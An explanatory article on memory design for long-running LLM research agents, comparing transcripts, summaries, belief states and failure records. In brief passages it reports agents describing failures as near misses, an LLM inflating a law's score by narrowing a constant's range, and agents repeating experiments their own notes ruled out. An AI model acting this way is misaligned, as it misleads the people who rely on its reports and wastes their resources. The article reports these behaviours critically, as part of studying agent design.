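# Structured memory summaries and raw transcripts in long-running LLM research agents

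## How a research agent carries its work from round to round

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces text in response. An LLM research agent connects such a model to software that runs code. The model proposes an experiment, the software runs it, and the model reads the result and proposes another. Some agents go through hundreds of experiments this way without human intervention. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents work on the open problem of how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and the agents outperformed human researchers.

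The model keeps nothing from one experiment to the next, so the software has to supply a record of the work so far each time. That record can be a full transcript or a short summary with fixed fields, such as the best result and the hypotheses already ruled out. The choice affects the cost of the run and determines whether the findings of experiment 12 are still available at experiment 200.

### Why the model starts from nothing

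*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software sends the model a prompt, and the model replies with either a final message or a request to use a tool, such as running a command. If the model requests a tool, the software runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt again. This repeats until the model stops requesting tools. The model processes text as tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. All the text it receives in one call is its context, and the context window is the maximum number of tokens it can handle in that call, including its reply. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, so an agent can fill the window before it finishes.

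The model does not change between calls. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the interface to the company's Claude models is stateless, so the developer sends the full history each time. The developer can even include made-up replies in that history. The model has access to earlier calls only through the text in the prompt. Anthropic is testing "message threads", which hold the conversation on its servers so that each request carries only the new messages. A thread expires five minutes after its last request, and the model still works from the whole conversation.

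### One round of autoresearch

*autoresearch*, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2026), is a research loop small enough to run on one graphics card. Its three main files are the data preparation and scoring code, which nobody edits during a run; the training script for a small language model, which the agent may change in any way; and a set of written directives, which the human edits. Every training run lasts exactly five minutes, so the scores are comparable whatever the agent changes, and the loop can run about 100 experiments overnight. Jabbarvaziri (2026) reports in *Remember, Don't Re-read* that the loop's first demonstration ran about 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements.

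A *round* is one cycle of proposing, running, reading the result and deciding what to do next. Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, adapted the loop to economic forecasting and printed the agent's directives in full, which show each step of a round. The agent reads the current script and the results log, then edits the script and saves a snapshot of it with git, a version-control program. It runs the fixed scoring code, sends the output to a file and extracts one number, the score. It then adds a line to the log with the snapshot, score, status (keep, discard or crash) and a few words on what it tried. If the score improved, the agent keeps the snapshot; otherwise, it rolls the script back.

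The agent logs each round before deciding whether to keep or roll back its changes, so an interruption between the two steps loses nothing. When an agent reached its context limit, Shin's software started a new one, which had only the files to work from. In the directives, Shin calls the log and the git history "your memory across sessions".

This memory holds little detail about most experiments. In one of Shin's three runs, the agent kept 42 of 232 experiments and discarded 188, and the other 2 crashed. Rolling back removes a discarded script from the history that a new session reads, so the new session finds only a single line for four in five experiments. A typical line gives a score of 1.9556, the status "discard" and a terse name for the method, but doesn't explain why the method did badly.

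### A running example

Suppose an agent has to find how the rate *r* of a chemical reaction depends on the concentration *C* of some substance. The true law, which the agent does not have, is

r = V·C/(K + C)

The rate climbs with concentration and levels off towards V, and K is the concentration at which it reaches half of V. In each round the agent picks a form of equation and some concentrations, measures the rates, fits the equation and decides what to try next. Let V be 10 and K be 2, in arbitrary units, and let each round add 2,000 tokens of messages, code and output. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

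By round 30 the agent has ruled out a straight line, a power law and an exponential curve that levels off too early, and it has a good fit with the true form. The prompt's contents at that point depend on which of five arrangements the software uses.

A **full transcript** records every message, action and tool output in order, word for word. At round 30 it holds the 29 earlier rounds, about 58,000 tokens. It includes the straight line's failure in round 3 and the measurements that ruled it out, along with every typing error and every repeated listing of the code.

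With a **sliding window**, the software sends only the most recent messages. Jabbarvaziri's agents keep 20. If a round takes four messages, the window reaches back to round 25, and the prompt contains five rounds of refinements to a good fit but no mention of the straight line, so nothing prevents the agent from trying it again.

Free-form compaction replaces older parts of the transcript with a summary that a model writes. *Context engineering* (He, 2026), a guide for developers using Claude, gives a default trigger of 150,000 tokens and a minimum of 50,000. In the example, the default would first trigger compaction at about round 75, and the minimum would trigger it after round 25. With the minimum, the prompt at round 30 would contain a summary followed by four rounds word for word. The summary might read, "Simple forms fit poorly. A saturating curve works well, with V near 10 and K near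 2." It may or may not name the forms that failed, depending on what the model wrote. In Codex, a person cannot check, because the current version returns the compacted conversation as an encrypted item, according to Bolin.

**Structured summary.** Here the fields are fixed and the agent or the software updates them every round. At round 30 the prompt might contain this:

```
Round:       30
Best form:   r = V·C/(K + C), with V = 10.0, K = 2.0
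Rejected:    r = a·C            round 3: predicts 27 at C = 8, measured 8.0
             r = a·C^b          round 7: log-log slope falls from 0.74 to 0.15
             r = V·(1 - e^(-C/K))  round 16: predicts 8.7 at C = 32, measured 9.4
Uncertain:   r = V·C^h/(K^h + C^h), h between 0.95 and 1.06
Confidence:  0.8 in best form (model's own estimate)
Next:        measure at C = 0.1 and C = 64
```

Jabbarvaziri's code-optimising agent works from a summary of this kind, which lists the best time so far, the last five results, one-line notes on strategy and the approaches that failed, followed by the best code. Jabbarvaziri calls this agent "stateful" and the one that re-reads everything "stateless". The model itself is stateless in both, and the agents differ in how much of the selection the surrounding software does.

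**Full record with lookup.** The raw data, logs and transcripts stay in files or a database outside the context. The prompt includes a short note on where things are and a tool for searching them. At round 30 the agent can still retrieve the measurements from round 3, but only if it searches for them.

Actual systems combine these methods. Shin's loop builds up a transcript within a session and uses the log between sessions. Jabbarvaziri's agents have a summary, a window of 20 messages and, for the tuning task, a tool that returns past results.

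### What re-reading costs

If each round adds *c* tokens and the software re-sends everything, the prompt in round *n* holds about *c*·*n* tokens, and the total over *n* rounds is about *c*·*n*²/2. With *c* at 2,000, thirty rounds use about 900,000 tokens. A run of 700 rounds, the length of the first autoresearch demonstration, would use 490 million, and its last prompt would hold 1.4 million.

A summary of fixed size costs the same every round. Say it takes 1,000 tokens, plus the 2,000 that the round itself generates: thirty rounds cost 90,000 tokens and 700 rounds cost 2.1 million. (This counts one call per round. An agent that makes several calls re-sends its context at each of them, which multiplies the totals under every arrangement.)

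The number of tokens added per round, *c*, varies widely. Jabbarvaziri's tuning task added about 200 tokens per round and the code task added 2,000 to 4,000, and the measured savings from a compact state differed accordingly. In He's demonstration, an agent reads review documents of about 41,000 tokens each. If an agent re-reads the whole results log every round, its total token use still grows quadratically, but each line is only a few dozen tokens, so the total stays low for hundreds of rounds.

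Prompt caching lowers the price of sending the same text again. When a model processes a prompt, it computes intermediate values for each token, which the provider can store. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, a later request can reuse these values up to the point where its text first differs from the earlier prompt. This suits a growing transcript, since each prompt is the previous one with something added at the end. On Anthropic's *Prompt caching* price list, reading stored text costs a tenth of the normal input price on most models and a fortieth on Claude Fable 5.2, while storing it costs 1.25 times the normal price.

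At those rates, the full transcript in the example costs much less than its raw token count suggests. Over thirty rounds, the agent re-reads 870,000 tokens at a tenth of the input price and stores 60,000 at 1.25 times the input price, which together cost as much as 162,000 ordinary input tokens. The summary is still cheaper, at 90,000, if software fills in the fields, as Jabbarvaziri's does. But output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens on Anthropic's list, so having the model rewrite the whole summary each round adds 150,000. The rewritten summary is then cheaper than the transcript only in runs longer than about 56 rounds, or about 220 at Fable 5.2's rate. With several calls per round, it would become cheaper after fewer rounds.

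The sliding window does even worse. Dropping the oldest message changes the text near the start of the prompt, so almost nothing after the fixed instructions matches the cache. At round 30, the five-round window costs about 12,000 tokens at full price, while the entire cached transcript costs the equivalent of 8,300. Compaction also breaks the match, but only when it runs.

Anthropic's default cache lasts five minutes from the start of the request, but an autoresearch experiment takes five minutes plus start-up time. The stored text therefore expires while the model waits for the result, and the user pays to store the whole transcript again with the next request. Anthropic's *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* warns about slow tool calls for this reason. A one-hour cache avoids the problem, but storage costs twice the normal input price. OpenAI's default is thirty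 minutes on its newer models.

Caching does not shorten the prompt, so the transcript fills the context window just as fast. Bolin describes the model's work as growing linearly instead of quadratically when the cache hits. This is right for the text the model has to process afresh, but the provider still charges for every cached token the model reads, so part of the bill still grows quadratically, though with a smaller multiplier. Caching also doesn't make a long context easier for the model to use. He describes "context rot", the tendency of models to recall information less accurately as the context gets longer, which sets in well before the window is full.

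### Measurements, reasoning and conversation

An agent's history contains measurements, reasoning and conversation, and software can keep or drop each of these separately. In round 16 of the example, the measurement is a rate of 9.4 at a concentration of 32. The reasoning is that the exponential curve cannot fit the other points and also reach that value, so it is ruled out. The conversation is everything else: the request to run the code, the warning about a missing library, and the second attempt.

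Existing tools differ in how much of the results and reasoning they keep. Shin's log keeps the score and drops nearly all the reasoning. A version of *autoresearch* adapted for Apple computers restores some of the reasoning by adding a daily log of key findings and open questions. Tool-result clearing, one of the methods in He's guide, deletes old tool outputs but keeps a record of each call and the model's comments on the outputs. He recommends it for outputs that the agent can fetch again. A file qualifies, but an experiment's result may not, because the agent would have to re-run the experiment unless somebody saved the data. Even a "full" transcript can have gaps. With older Claude models, Anthropic's interface removes the model's earlier private reasoning when a new user message arrives, while with newer models it keeps that reasoning by default.

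AI Engineer's *Autoresearch and Automated Experimentation* states that a generated summary records an interpretation and may omit the observations behind it. Its example is A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that makes new materials. In a 2026 correction, researchers reanalysed the original X-ray measurements by hand. This supported 36 of the 40 successes that the laboratory had reported and left four inconclusive. The researchers did not need to remake any materials because they had the measurements as well as the conclusions.

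The same could happen to the rate-law agent. Suppose that in round 40 it finds that its instrument reads too high at concentrations above 20. It had rejected the exponential curve because of a reading at 32. If it kept that reading, it can correct it and refit the curve. If its summary has only "exponential: rejected", it has no reason to connect the faulty instrument with the rejection.

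## When a summary can replace the full history

The rate-law agent could recheck one rejected law if its summary kept the reading at a concentration of 32. Decision theory gives an exact condition under which a summary avoids every loss of this kind, but research agents rarely meet it.

### What a sufficient summary preserves

A summary is *sufficient* if the agent can choose its next action from it as well as from the whole history, and can update it using only the summary itself and the newest result. (An agent that had to go back to the transcript for each update would still need the transcript.)

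The theory deals with partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), in which a system has a state that the agent never sees. The agent picks an action, earns a reward that depends on the state, and receives an output that gives partial evidence about the state. For the rate-law agent, the hidden state is the true law, an action is a choice of concentration, and the output is a measured rate.

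Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, give two conditions for a sufficient summary, which they call an information state. For every possible history and every action:

- the summary and the action give the same expected reward as the full history and the action;
- the summary and the action give the same probabilities for the next summary as the full history and the action.

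If both conditions hold, the best strategy that uses only the summary does as well as the best strategy that uses the full history. The full history itself meets them trivially, as *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) points out. A sliding window does not always meet them, and Sinha and Mahajan use it as their counterexample.

The standard sufficient summary is a *belief state*: a probability, or weight, for each possible hidden state, given everything the agent has seen. Bayes' rule updates it. In the form that *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) uses, the rule takes the old belief and the new observation and needs nothing else:

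new weight of a law = old weight × probability of the new result under that law, divided by the total over all laws

Suppose the rate-law agent is considering two laws and starts with a weight of 0.5 on each. One is the saturating law, r = 10·C/(2 + C). The other is the exponential, r = 8.7·(1 − e^(−C/2.5)). The instrument's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, so the probability of a reading that misses a law's prediction by *d* is proportional to e^(−d²/0.08). Three measurements then move the weights like this:

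| Concentration | Measured rate | Saturating law predicts | Exponential predicts | Weight of saturating law | Weight of exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.3 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 32 | 9.4 | 9.4 | 8.7 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

In the first row, the saturating law is off by 0.2, which gives a factor of 0.61, and the exponential law is exactly right, which gives a factor of 1. Multiplying each factor by 0.5 and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives 0.38 for the saturating law and 0.62 for the exponential. The exponential law is wrong but ahead at this point, and the later readings correct that.

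The agent could now delete all three measurements. The two weights are enough to predict the next reading and to choose a concentration that would separate the laws further, and the agent can update them using only the next reading. Real laws have constants that the agent doesn't know in advance, so a real belief state needs a weight for every combination of constants the agent considers. This makes the belief state larger, but the agent could still delete the measurements.

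### A third law at round 20

Now suppose that at round 20 the model proposes a law that was not on the list:

r = 9.7·C^1.2/(1.65^1.2 + C^1.2)

The third law predicts rates of 5.4, 8.4 and 9.4 at the three concentrations. The agent has only two numbers, 0.999 and 0.001, which compare the old laws with each other. It can't use them to work out how well the third law fits or how much weight to give it.

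If the instrument had read 5.4, 8.4 and 9.4 instead of 4.8, 8.0 and 9.4, the same calculation would have produced exactly the same two weights. But the hypothetical readings are about 55 times more probable under the new law than under the saturating law, while the actual readings in the table are about 400 times less probable. An agent that kept only the weights can't tell whether the evidence favors the new law unless it can retrieve the measurements or repeat them.

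The faulty instrument causes the same problem even though there is no new law. Correcting the reading at 32 changes its probability under every law. The old weights include the probability of the wrong reading as a factor, and the agent can't replace that factor without knowing what the wrong reading was.

Fitting a straight line is a more familiar example. To fit rate *y* against concentration *x* by least squares, an agent needs six running totals: the number of measurements and the sums of x, y, x², xy and y². It can compute the slope, intercept and total squared error from these totals, however many measurements it has taken. For the three readings in the table, the totals are 3, 42, 22.2, 1,092, 374.4 and 175.4, and the best line has a slope of 0.126, an intercept of 5.63 and a total squared error of 3.09. The agent can discard each new reading after updating the totals.

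The totals are not enough to fit the saturating law, though. Its squared error includes the sum of y·C/(K + C), and the unknown K appears in every term, so each candidate value of K needs its own totals. Rates of 7.0, 5.3 and 9.9 at the same three concentrations give the same six totals as the original readings, apart from rounding, so the two sets are equivalent for fitting a line. But these rates fall and then rise, which no saturating curve does, while the original readings fit one closely.

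A belief summary is sufficient only for a fixed set of hypotheses and a fixed model of the instrument's errors. Sinha and Mahajan list this dependence on a known model as one of two limitations of belief states (the other is the amount of computation they require). The dependence is acceptable for a robot that tracks its position on a known map, but a research agent spends much of its time proposing hypotheses that weren't listed when the run began.

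### Scoring each new law on all the data

*Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) describes an agent built for this situation. The agent keeps a belief state over candidate laws and stores every measurement. One of its tests, ChemBench, has 57 simulated chemical reactions whose rates can depend on seven inputs, such as concentrations, temperature and acidity. The agent starts with three measurements and chooses 22 more.

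The first pool of candidates contains nine textbook laws and up to twelve that an LLM proposes. Software fits the constants of each law and computes a score, the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = N·log(RSS/N) + k·log(N)

Here N is the number of measurements, RSS is the total squared error scaled by the expected noise, and k is the number of constants in the law. A lower BIC is better, so an extra constant helps only if it reduces the error enough to outweigh the log(N) it adds. A law's weight is proportional to e^(−BIC/2). The software then picks the experiment for which the candidate laws' weighted predictions differ most.

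When the best law misses a new measurement by too much, the software asks the LLM for about six more candidates. It fits each of them to all the measurements so far, recomputes the weights and drops the weakest laws. The LLM proposes the forms of the equations but does not set the weights. In one run that Murphy plots, poor fits triggered new proposals at steps 6 and 15. At step 15, three new laws replaced three old ones, and the prediction error fell sharply when one of them became the best law. An agent that had kept only the old weights could not have scored that law, because it would have had no earlier measurements to fit it to.

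Murphy also describes an update that takes less computation for laws already in the pool. It multiplies each law's running score by the probability of the newest result, as in the table above, so total computation grows in proportion to the number of experiments instead of its square. This works only for a law that has been in the pool from the start. A new law has no running score, so Murphy's software fits it to the full data.

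Even for the old laws, updating without the full history becomes less reliable over time. The software represents its knowledge of a law's constants with a finite set of trial values, 64 in the experiments on simulated neurons. It periodically copies the values that fit well and drops the rest. After enough rounds, only a few distinct values remain, and the agent looks more certain than it should. Murphy's remedies may require the full history again.

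Storing the data leaves two problems open. First, the software scores a law on the same measurements the LLM saw when proposing it. Murphy warns that the LLM can inflate a law's score by narrowing the allowed range of a constant around a good fit, and suggests testing such ranges only on later data. Second, the LLM may not propose the right law. With 15 measurements, the agent recovered the saturating law of the running example almost perfectly, with a prediction error of 0.002. On another reaction, where the rate is a simple power of the concentration, it settled on a saturating form, and its error of 0.115 exceeded the passing limit of 0.05.

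### The coin-toss argument

A summary of limited size can't keep every detail an agent might later need, and a hypothesis formed late is one case of this limit. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent with a tool that tosses a coin and reports each outcome. The agent compacts its history into a summary of limited size. If it might later need the outcome of any particular toss, it must eventually fail, because the summary can't hold them all.

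A thousand coin tosses can come out in 2^1000 ways, but a 900-bit summary can take only 2^900 forms, so some different sequences must share a summary. Two such sequences differ in at least one toss. However well the summary is written, an agent relying on it will get that toss wrong for one of the two sequences.

The argument for keeping the full history is weaker when the agent's future questions are known. An agent that only has to estimate a coin's bias needs the number of heads and the number of tosses, and can forget their order. It is harder for a research agent to know what it can forget, because a new hypothesis may depend on any old measurement.

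Belcak and colleagues argue for short contexts, and in their benchmark runs frequent compaction reduced accuracy only slightly. They respond to the coin-toss example by pointing out that information can be available without being in the context. The software can keep every message in a searchable record and give the agent a tool for reading parts of it, so the agent can look up toss 417 when it needs it. This removes the counting problem, since the record grows with the history, but it works only if the agent has a reason to look.

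### Why the full history can still mislead

Keeping the full history in the prompt is the safest way to ensure sufficiency, because it preserves all the evidence. But Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) argue in *Belief-State Engine* that an LLM with the full history can still decide badly, since it has to work out what the evidence adds up to from raw text at every call. Two histories can support exactly the same belief but differ in order, length and wording, and the model may act differently on them because it responds to the text.

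The Tiger problem, the main test, shows how different histories can lead to the same belief. A tiger is behind one of two doors. Opening the other door earns 10 points, opening the tiger's door loses 100, and listening loses 1 but identifies the correct side 85% of the time. An agent that has heard "left, right, left" should have the same belief as one that has heard "left" once, that the tiger is on the left with probability 0.85, even though the first agent's prompt is three times as long and contains a contradiction.

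In Chattopadhayay and Halder's agent, software outside the LLM applies Bayes' rule after each observation and shows the LLM only the resulting probabilities, not the history. With OpenAI's GPT-4o making the choices, this agent succeeded in 38 of 40 games. An agent that saw only the latest observation succeeded in 32, as did one that kept its belief as free text.

Both weaker agents scored lower because they opened a door on their first turn in every game, after a single reading. One reading gives 85% certainty, and opening a door at that point loses 6.5 points on average, while opening after two readings that agree gains about 6.7. The agent with the calculated probabilities listened 1.45 more times on average before it opened a door.

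This is weak evidence about long histories, because games that end on the first turn have no history to misread. Chattopadhayay and Halder had planned to test an agent with a growing transcript but did not have the budget. A repeat of the winning set-up, run for another comparison, succeeded in only 21 of 25 games. In a larger problem with 64 hidden states, the free-text agent had the highest average score, though the differences were within the noise. A more relevant test on that problem used 24 pairs of different histories that supported the same belief. The free-text agent's choices varied more within a pair than those of the agent with calculated probabilities, which is the inconsistency expected from the argument. However, the free-text agent wrote summaries, and nobody measured this inconsistency in an agent that re-read transcripts.

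Murphy's experiments support this point better. In the chemistry and neuron tests, one comparison agent received all of the Model Discovery Agent's measurements in its prompt and predicted new results directly. Its predictions were worse than those of the laws fitted to the same data. Murphy cautions that the two methods used different kinds and amounts of computation, so the gap can't be attributed to the form of the memory alone.

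### Agents that act from a written belief

Most agent tasks have no clear list of hidden states, so practical systems write the belief in words. *PABU* (Jiang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) trained models to carry forward the user's request, the current stage of the task, the actions already tried at this stage, the actions now available, and any past observations the model selected. This summary contains no probabilities. On eight text environments from the AgentGym collection, the paper's 8-billion-parameter model completed 81.0% of tasks, compared with 65.4% for the best earlier model trained to use full histories.

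That comparison overstates the benefit of the belief state, because the two models also had different training. Jiang and colleagues ran a fairer comparison on the household tasks in the collection, using a smaller model. Among agents with full histories, better training examples raised the success rate from 48.5% to 84.5%. Switching from the history to the written belief, with the same number of examples and the same improved actions, raised it to 90.0%. The belief agent read about half as many tokens (502,000 against 1,016,000) but wrote more (26,000 against 15,000). Most of the improvement came from the training examples, but the compact belief did at least as well as the history and used fewer tokens overall.

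The team also removed parts of the context one at a time, and how much this hurt performance depended on the task. In the word-guessing game Wordle, the agent needed both its past guesses and the feedback on them. In a crafting game where the agent follows recipes, it relied heavily on past observations and little on past actions. The household agent needed its past actions but could manage without old observations.

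Models without such training do much worse. *ABBEL* (Lidayan, Bjorner et al., 2025) tested existing models on five games, including Wordle, Mastermind and Twenty Questions. At each step, the model updated a written summary of its beliefs using its last action and the new observation, then chose its next action from that summary alone. Compared with the same models reading the full history, success fell by up to 50% for DeepSeek V3, 58% for DeepSeek R1 and 17% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three are now old models.

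Where the gap was large, agents that had both the history and the written beliefs generally did better than agents with beliefs alone. The problem was therefore what the beliefs left out or got wrong, not the act of writing them. In Mastermind, for example, a model might wrongly assume the secret code had no repeated digits, then carry that assumption into every later step. Contradictory feedback eventually exposed such errors, but by then the model had wasted turns. With the full history, it could have caught the error earlier and rebuilt the belief from the original feedback.

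Mastermind has a fixed set of possible codes, so a perfect belief would have lost nothing, and all the losses came from how the models wrote and updated their beliefs. A research agent faces this updating problem as well as the late-hypothesis problem.

By step 20, the belief summaries averaged 21% of the length of the history for DeepSeek V3, 27% for R1 and 52% for Gemini. Gemini's were longer because it copied every answer word for word in some games, and in Twenty Questions its summary grew longer than the history. R1 generated 24% fewer reasoning tokens per step, since it no longer had to work out the state of the game from scratch before each move.

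Lidayan and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write better beliefs. In a code-guessing game, their software computed from the history which digits were still possible at each position and rewarded the model when its belief matched. The model trained with this check made 9.0 wrong guesses per game, compared with 10.8 for one trained on beliefs without it and 9.7 for one trained on full histories. Its longest context was about 800 tokens, compared with 2,050 for the full-history model.

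This check also needs a known list of possibilities, so that software can calculate the correct belief. For a programming task with no such list, the team rewarded beliefs from which the model could reconstruct the latest observation. The agent passed 47.9% of tests with the reward and 45.5% without it, while the full-history agent passed 51.9%. On a third task, answering up to 16 questions by searching a database, trained belief agents matched full-history agents without any check. None of these tasks lasted more than 20 steps, while one of Shin's runs included 232 experiments.

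## Recording rejected hypotheses and failed experiments

Most experiments in a long run fail. Shin's agent, for example, discarded 188 of 232. A summary tends to drop these failures first, because the best result fits on one line and shapes the next experiment, while the list of failures grows every round and most of it has no bearing on the next step. The omission isn't apparent until the agent proposes one of the failed experiments again.

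The details around a failure disappear even more easily. *MemFail* (2026), a set of tests for agent memory, gives the example of "I am deathly allergic to peanuts" being shortened to "allergic to peanuts". In a failed experiment, the equivalent detail is usually the conditions under which it failed. Badly designed software can also lose everything useful. In *Organon* (2026), a system of agents for scientific discovery, a digest kept only the first line of each worker's report. On one task that line was always the same notice about verification, so the memory held nothing useful until the agent switched to the line describing the change.

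### What forgetting costs

Anthropic's *long running Claude* advises developers to have the agent log failed approaches and the reasons they failed, because later sessions will otherwise try the same approaches again. Its sample entry records that an equation solver could not handle a "stiff" system (one that mixes very fast and very slow changes) and names the solver that replaced it.

*LLM-ACES* (Abhyankar, Li et al., 2026) measured how often an agent repeats itself when it can't see its past attempts. The method looks for the differential equations that govern a changing system. In each of ten rounds, an LLM proposes up to three sets of operators, such as multiplication and sine. A search program builds equations from each set and fits them to the data. The software then runs the experiment for which the fitted equations' predictions differ most. The LLM's prompt lists every operator set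 tried so far, plus the two best and two worst equations for each variable.

The full method recovered the true form of 26 of the 30 test systems. Without the memory, it recovered 23, and 24% of the LLM's proposals repeated earlier operator sets.

The repeats may not explain the three lost systems. Another variant kept the memory but no longer asked for distinct proposals or filtered out duplicates. Repeats made up 20% of its proposals, and it still recovered 26 systems, though it explored fewer distinct operator sets (23.8 per run against 27.3). The loss may instead come from hiding the old equations, since the LLM could no longer see what had fitted well and badly. Three systems is also a small gap, since the team reports one run per system, and two variants that lacked other components also recovered 23.

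A repeat wastes a little computing time in *LLM-ACES*, but it can be far more expensive elsewhere. In *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran two research agents on Amazon's book recommendations for twelve weeks and more than 220 experiments. About five of the more expensive agent's experiments repeated configurations that its records already listed as failures. Each experiment took 9 to 19 hours on several graphics cards and cost hundreds of dollars, so the repeats took roughly 45 to 95 hours.

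The cheaper agent tested 100 epochs (100 passes through the training data) at least six times, even though its notes said "100 epochs causes overfitting—do not re-test". Chandran and colleagues report that their agents justified such repeats by arguing that the context was different this time.

Recording lessons was also not enough to prevent related mistakes in *DeepEdu-F* (2026), which describes an agent for Vietnamese education. The agent adapted during a run of 500 tasks and failed 142 times. Of those failures, 115 were followed by at least one other with a closely similar description and diagnosis, and 73 by at least five. These counts don't show how many failures the lessons prevented.

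### What a failure entry should hold

The Amazon note gives a verdict and a one-word cause, but not the amount of data, the model's size or how much worse the score got. The campaign later moved to larger data and different inputs, and more data can reduce overfitting, so an agent reading the note couldn't tell whether the verdict still applied. One re-test after such a change would have been reasonable, but six are hard to defend.

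A fuller entry for the rate-law agent's rejected exponential could look like this:

```
Form tested:  r = V·(1 - e^(-C/K)), best fit V = 8.7, K = 2.5
Test:         least-squares fit to 12 readings, round 16
Conditions:   C from 0.5 to 32, 25 °C, solution batch 3
Misfit:       0.7 at C = 32, or 3.5 times the instrument's error
Cause:        hypothesis (code checked; instrument not recalibrated)
Reopen if:    readings above C = 20 prove unreliable
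Data:         runs/016.csv
```

The exact form matters because "exponential" covers many equations, and the agent has tested only one. The range of conditions matters because a law can fail in one range and work in another. The straight line, for example, is wrong overall but comes within 5% of the true rate below a concentration of 0.1. The size of the misfit lets the agent distinguish hypotheses that almost fit from those that are far off.

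The cause is the hardest field to fill in. A hypothesis can look wrong because the code has a bug, the run timed out or the instrument misread. Wang (2026), in *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch*, makes the agent choose from fixed lists instead of describing the failure freely:

| Field | Choices |
|---|---|
| Layer | implementation, communication or method; for scientific work also hypothesis or measurement |
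| Scope | this attempt only, a range of conditions, or general |
| Degree | contradicted, partial, inconclusive, unstable, caused by an artifact, or overclaimed |
| Action | retry, change the method, narrow the claim, or abandon the route |

A separate "curator" model fills in the record from the code, logs and outputs after the attempt ends, because the agent that failed may describe its attempt as a near miss. Before the next experiment, the research agent must mark each record as adopted or rejected and give a reason. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) uses a related format. Each supposed cause of failure needs support from what happened next in the run, and each lesson includes the conditions under which it does and does not apply.

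One of Wang's examples shows why the cause of a failure matters. An agent had to map one person's brain recordings onto another's. It tried three versions of the same kind of neural network, and all three timed out. A log entry of "neural network: failed" would suggest that the network could not learn the mapping, but the timeouts had left that unknown. The curator attributed the failures to computing time and recommended a simple linear regression, and the next attempt passed.

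The results are less clear across 38 scientific coding tasks. A first attempt passed 31.6% of tasks, as did a fresh attempt with no memory. Adding one structured record of the first failure raised this to 36.8%, a gain of two tasks. Three rounds of debugging with the raw code and error messages reached 44.7%. A fourth attempt that saw only a record distilled from three failed rounds reached 47.4%, but that is only one more task, and it had the benefit of an extra attempt. The record was 28% shorter than the raw feedback, but the whole procedure used about 101,000 tokens per task, compared with 56,000 for debugging with raw feedback, because the curator also uses tokens to read and write. The record saves tokens only if agents reuse it several times.

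Wang also tested a bank of records on simulations of interacting water waves. Agents solved none of three problems without the bank, one with only the records of successes, and all three with only the records of failures. The successes transferred badly because the conditions changed. An amount of artificial smoothing that was safe for gentle waves was 13 orders of magnitude too weak for a steep wave front, and one of the failure records included a warning about this.

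However, these records also included successes. The agent on the steep-front problem noted that the record included a smoothing level that had already worked on the same starting wave. The agent therefore had a large part of the answer, so the result is better evidence for the value of a good record than for the value of recording negative results. In a harder test with a different system of equations, agents with the old bank solved two of four problems, and agents without it solved none.

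### A correct law on the rejected list

Suppose the rate-law agent's run had gone differently. An inhibitor, a substance that competes with the reactant and slows the reaction, has contaminated some of its solutions. With inhibitor at concentration I, the law is

r = V·C/(K·(1 + I/J) + C)

where J is the inhibitor concentration that doubles the effective K. With no inhibitor, this is the saturating law from before, with V = 10 and K = 2. The agent uses ready-made solutions from several batches and doesn't know that two of them are contaminated. (The numbers are again invented.)

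| Concentration C | Inhibitor, in multiples of J | Rate without inhibitor | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 1 | 8.0 | 6.7 |
| 32 | 16 | 9.4 | 4.8 |

The best saturating curve through the four measurements misses the last two by 1.1 each, more than five times the instrument's error of 0.2. The agent rejects the correct law. It then tries a law in which the reactant itself slows the reaction at high concentrations:

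r = V·C/(K + C + C²/S)

With V = 10, K = 2 and S = 32, this law comes within 0.2 of every measurement, so the agent adopts it. Repeating the measurements with the same batches would only make the agent more confident.

The agent can't record a contamination it hasn't noticed, but it can record what it left unchecked. Compare two versions of the entry:

```
Version 1
Rejected:  r = V·C/(K + C)   misses by 1.1 at C = 8 and C = 32

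Version 2
Rejected:  r = V·C/(K + C)   misses by 1.1 at C = 8 and C = 32,
           while inhibitor uncontrolled (batches 5 and 6 not checked)
```

With version 1, the agent has no reason to go back. It measures at a concentration of 64 to pin down S, and happens to use a clean batch. Its new law predicts 3.3 and the instrument reads 9.7. The new law has failed and the saturating law is on the rejected list, so the agent looks for a more complicated law that rises, falls and rises again.

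With version 2, the obvious next step is to check the assumption. The agent repeats the measurement at 32 with a solution it has tested for purity. On their own, the two clean readings fit a saturating law that predicts 9.4, while the rival law predicts 4.8. The instrument reads 9.4. After one more measurement, at 8, the agent returns to the correct law.

The physicist Pierre Duhem described the general problem in 1906. A hypothesis makes predictions only when combined with auxiliary assumptions, such as that the solutions are pure, the instrument works and the code is correct. If a prediction fails, it follows only that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine took this further in 1951, arguing that a person can keep any statement, whatever the evidence, by changing enough of their other beliefs.

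Probabilities can show how much a misfit should lower confidence in a hypothesis. Suppose the agent was 90% sure of the saturating law and, independently, 95% sure that its solutions were clean. The misfit rules out both being true, which leaves three cases: the law is wrong and the solutions are clean (0.095), the law is right and the solutions are contaminated (0.045), or the law is wrong and the solutions are contaminated (0.005). If the misfit is equally likely in all three, the law's probability falls to 0.045/0.145, or 31%. The law is then much less likely, but not ruled out. A purity test would return its probability to 90% if it found contamination, or reduce it to zero if it showed that the solutions were clean.

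### When to reopen a rejection

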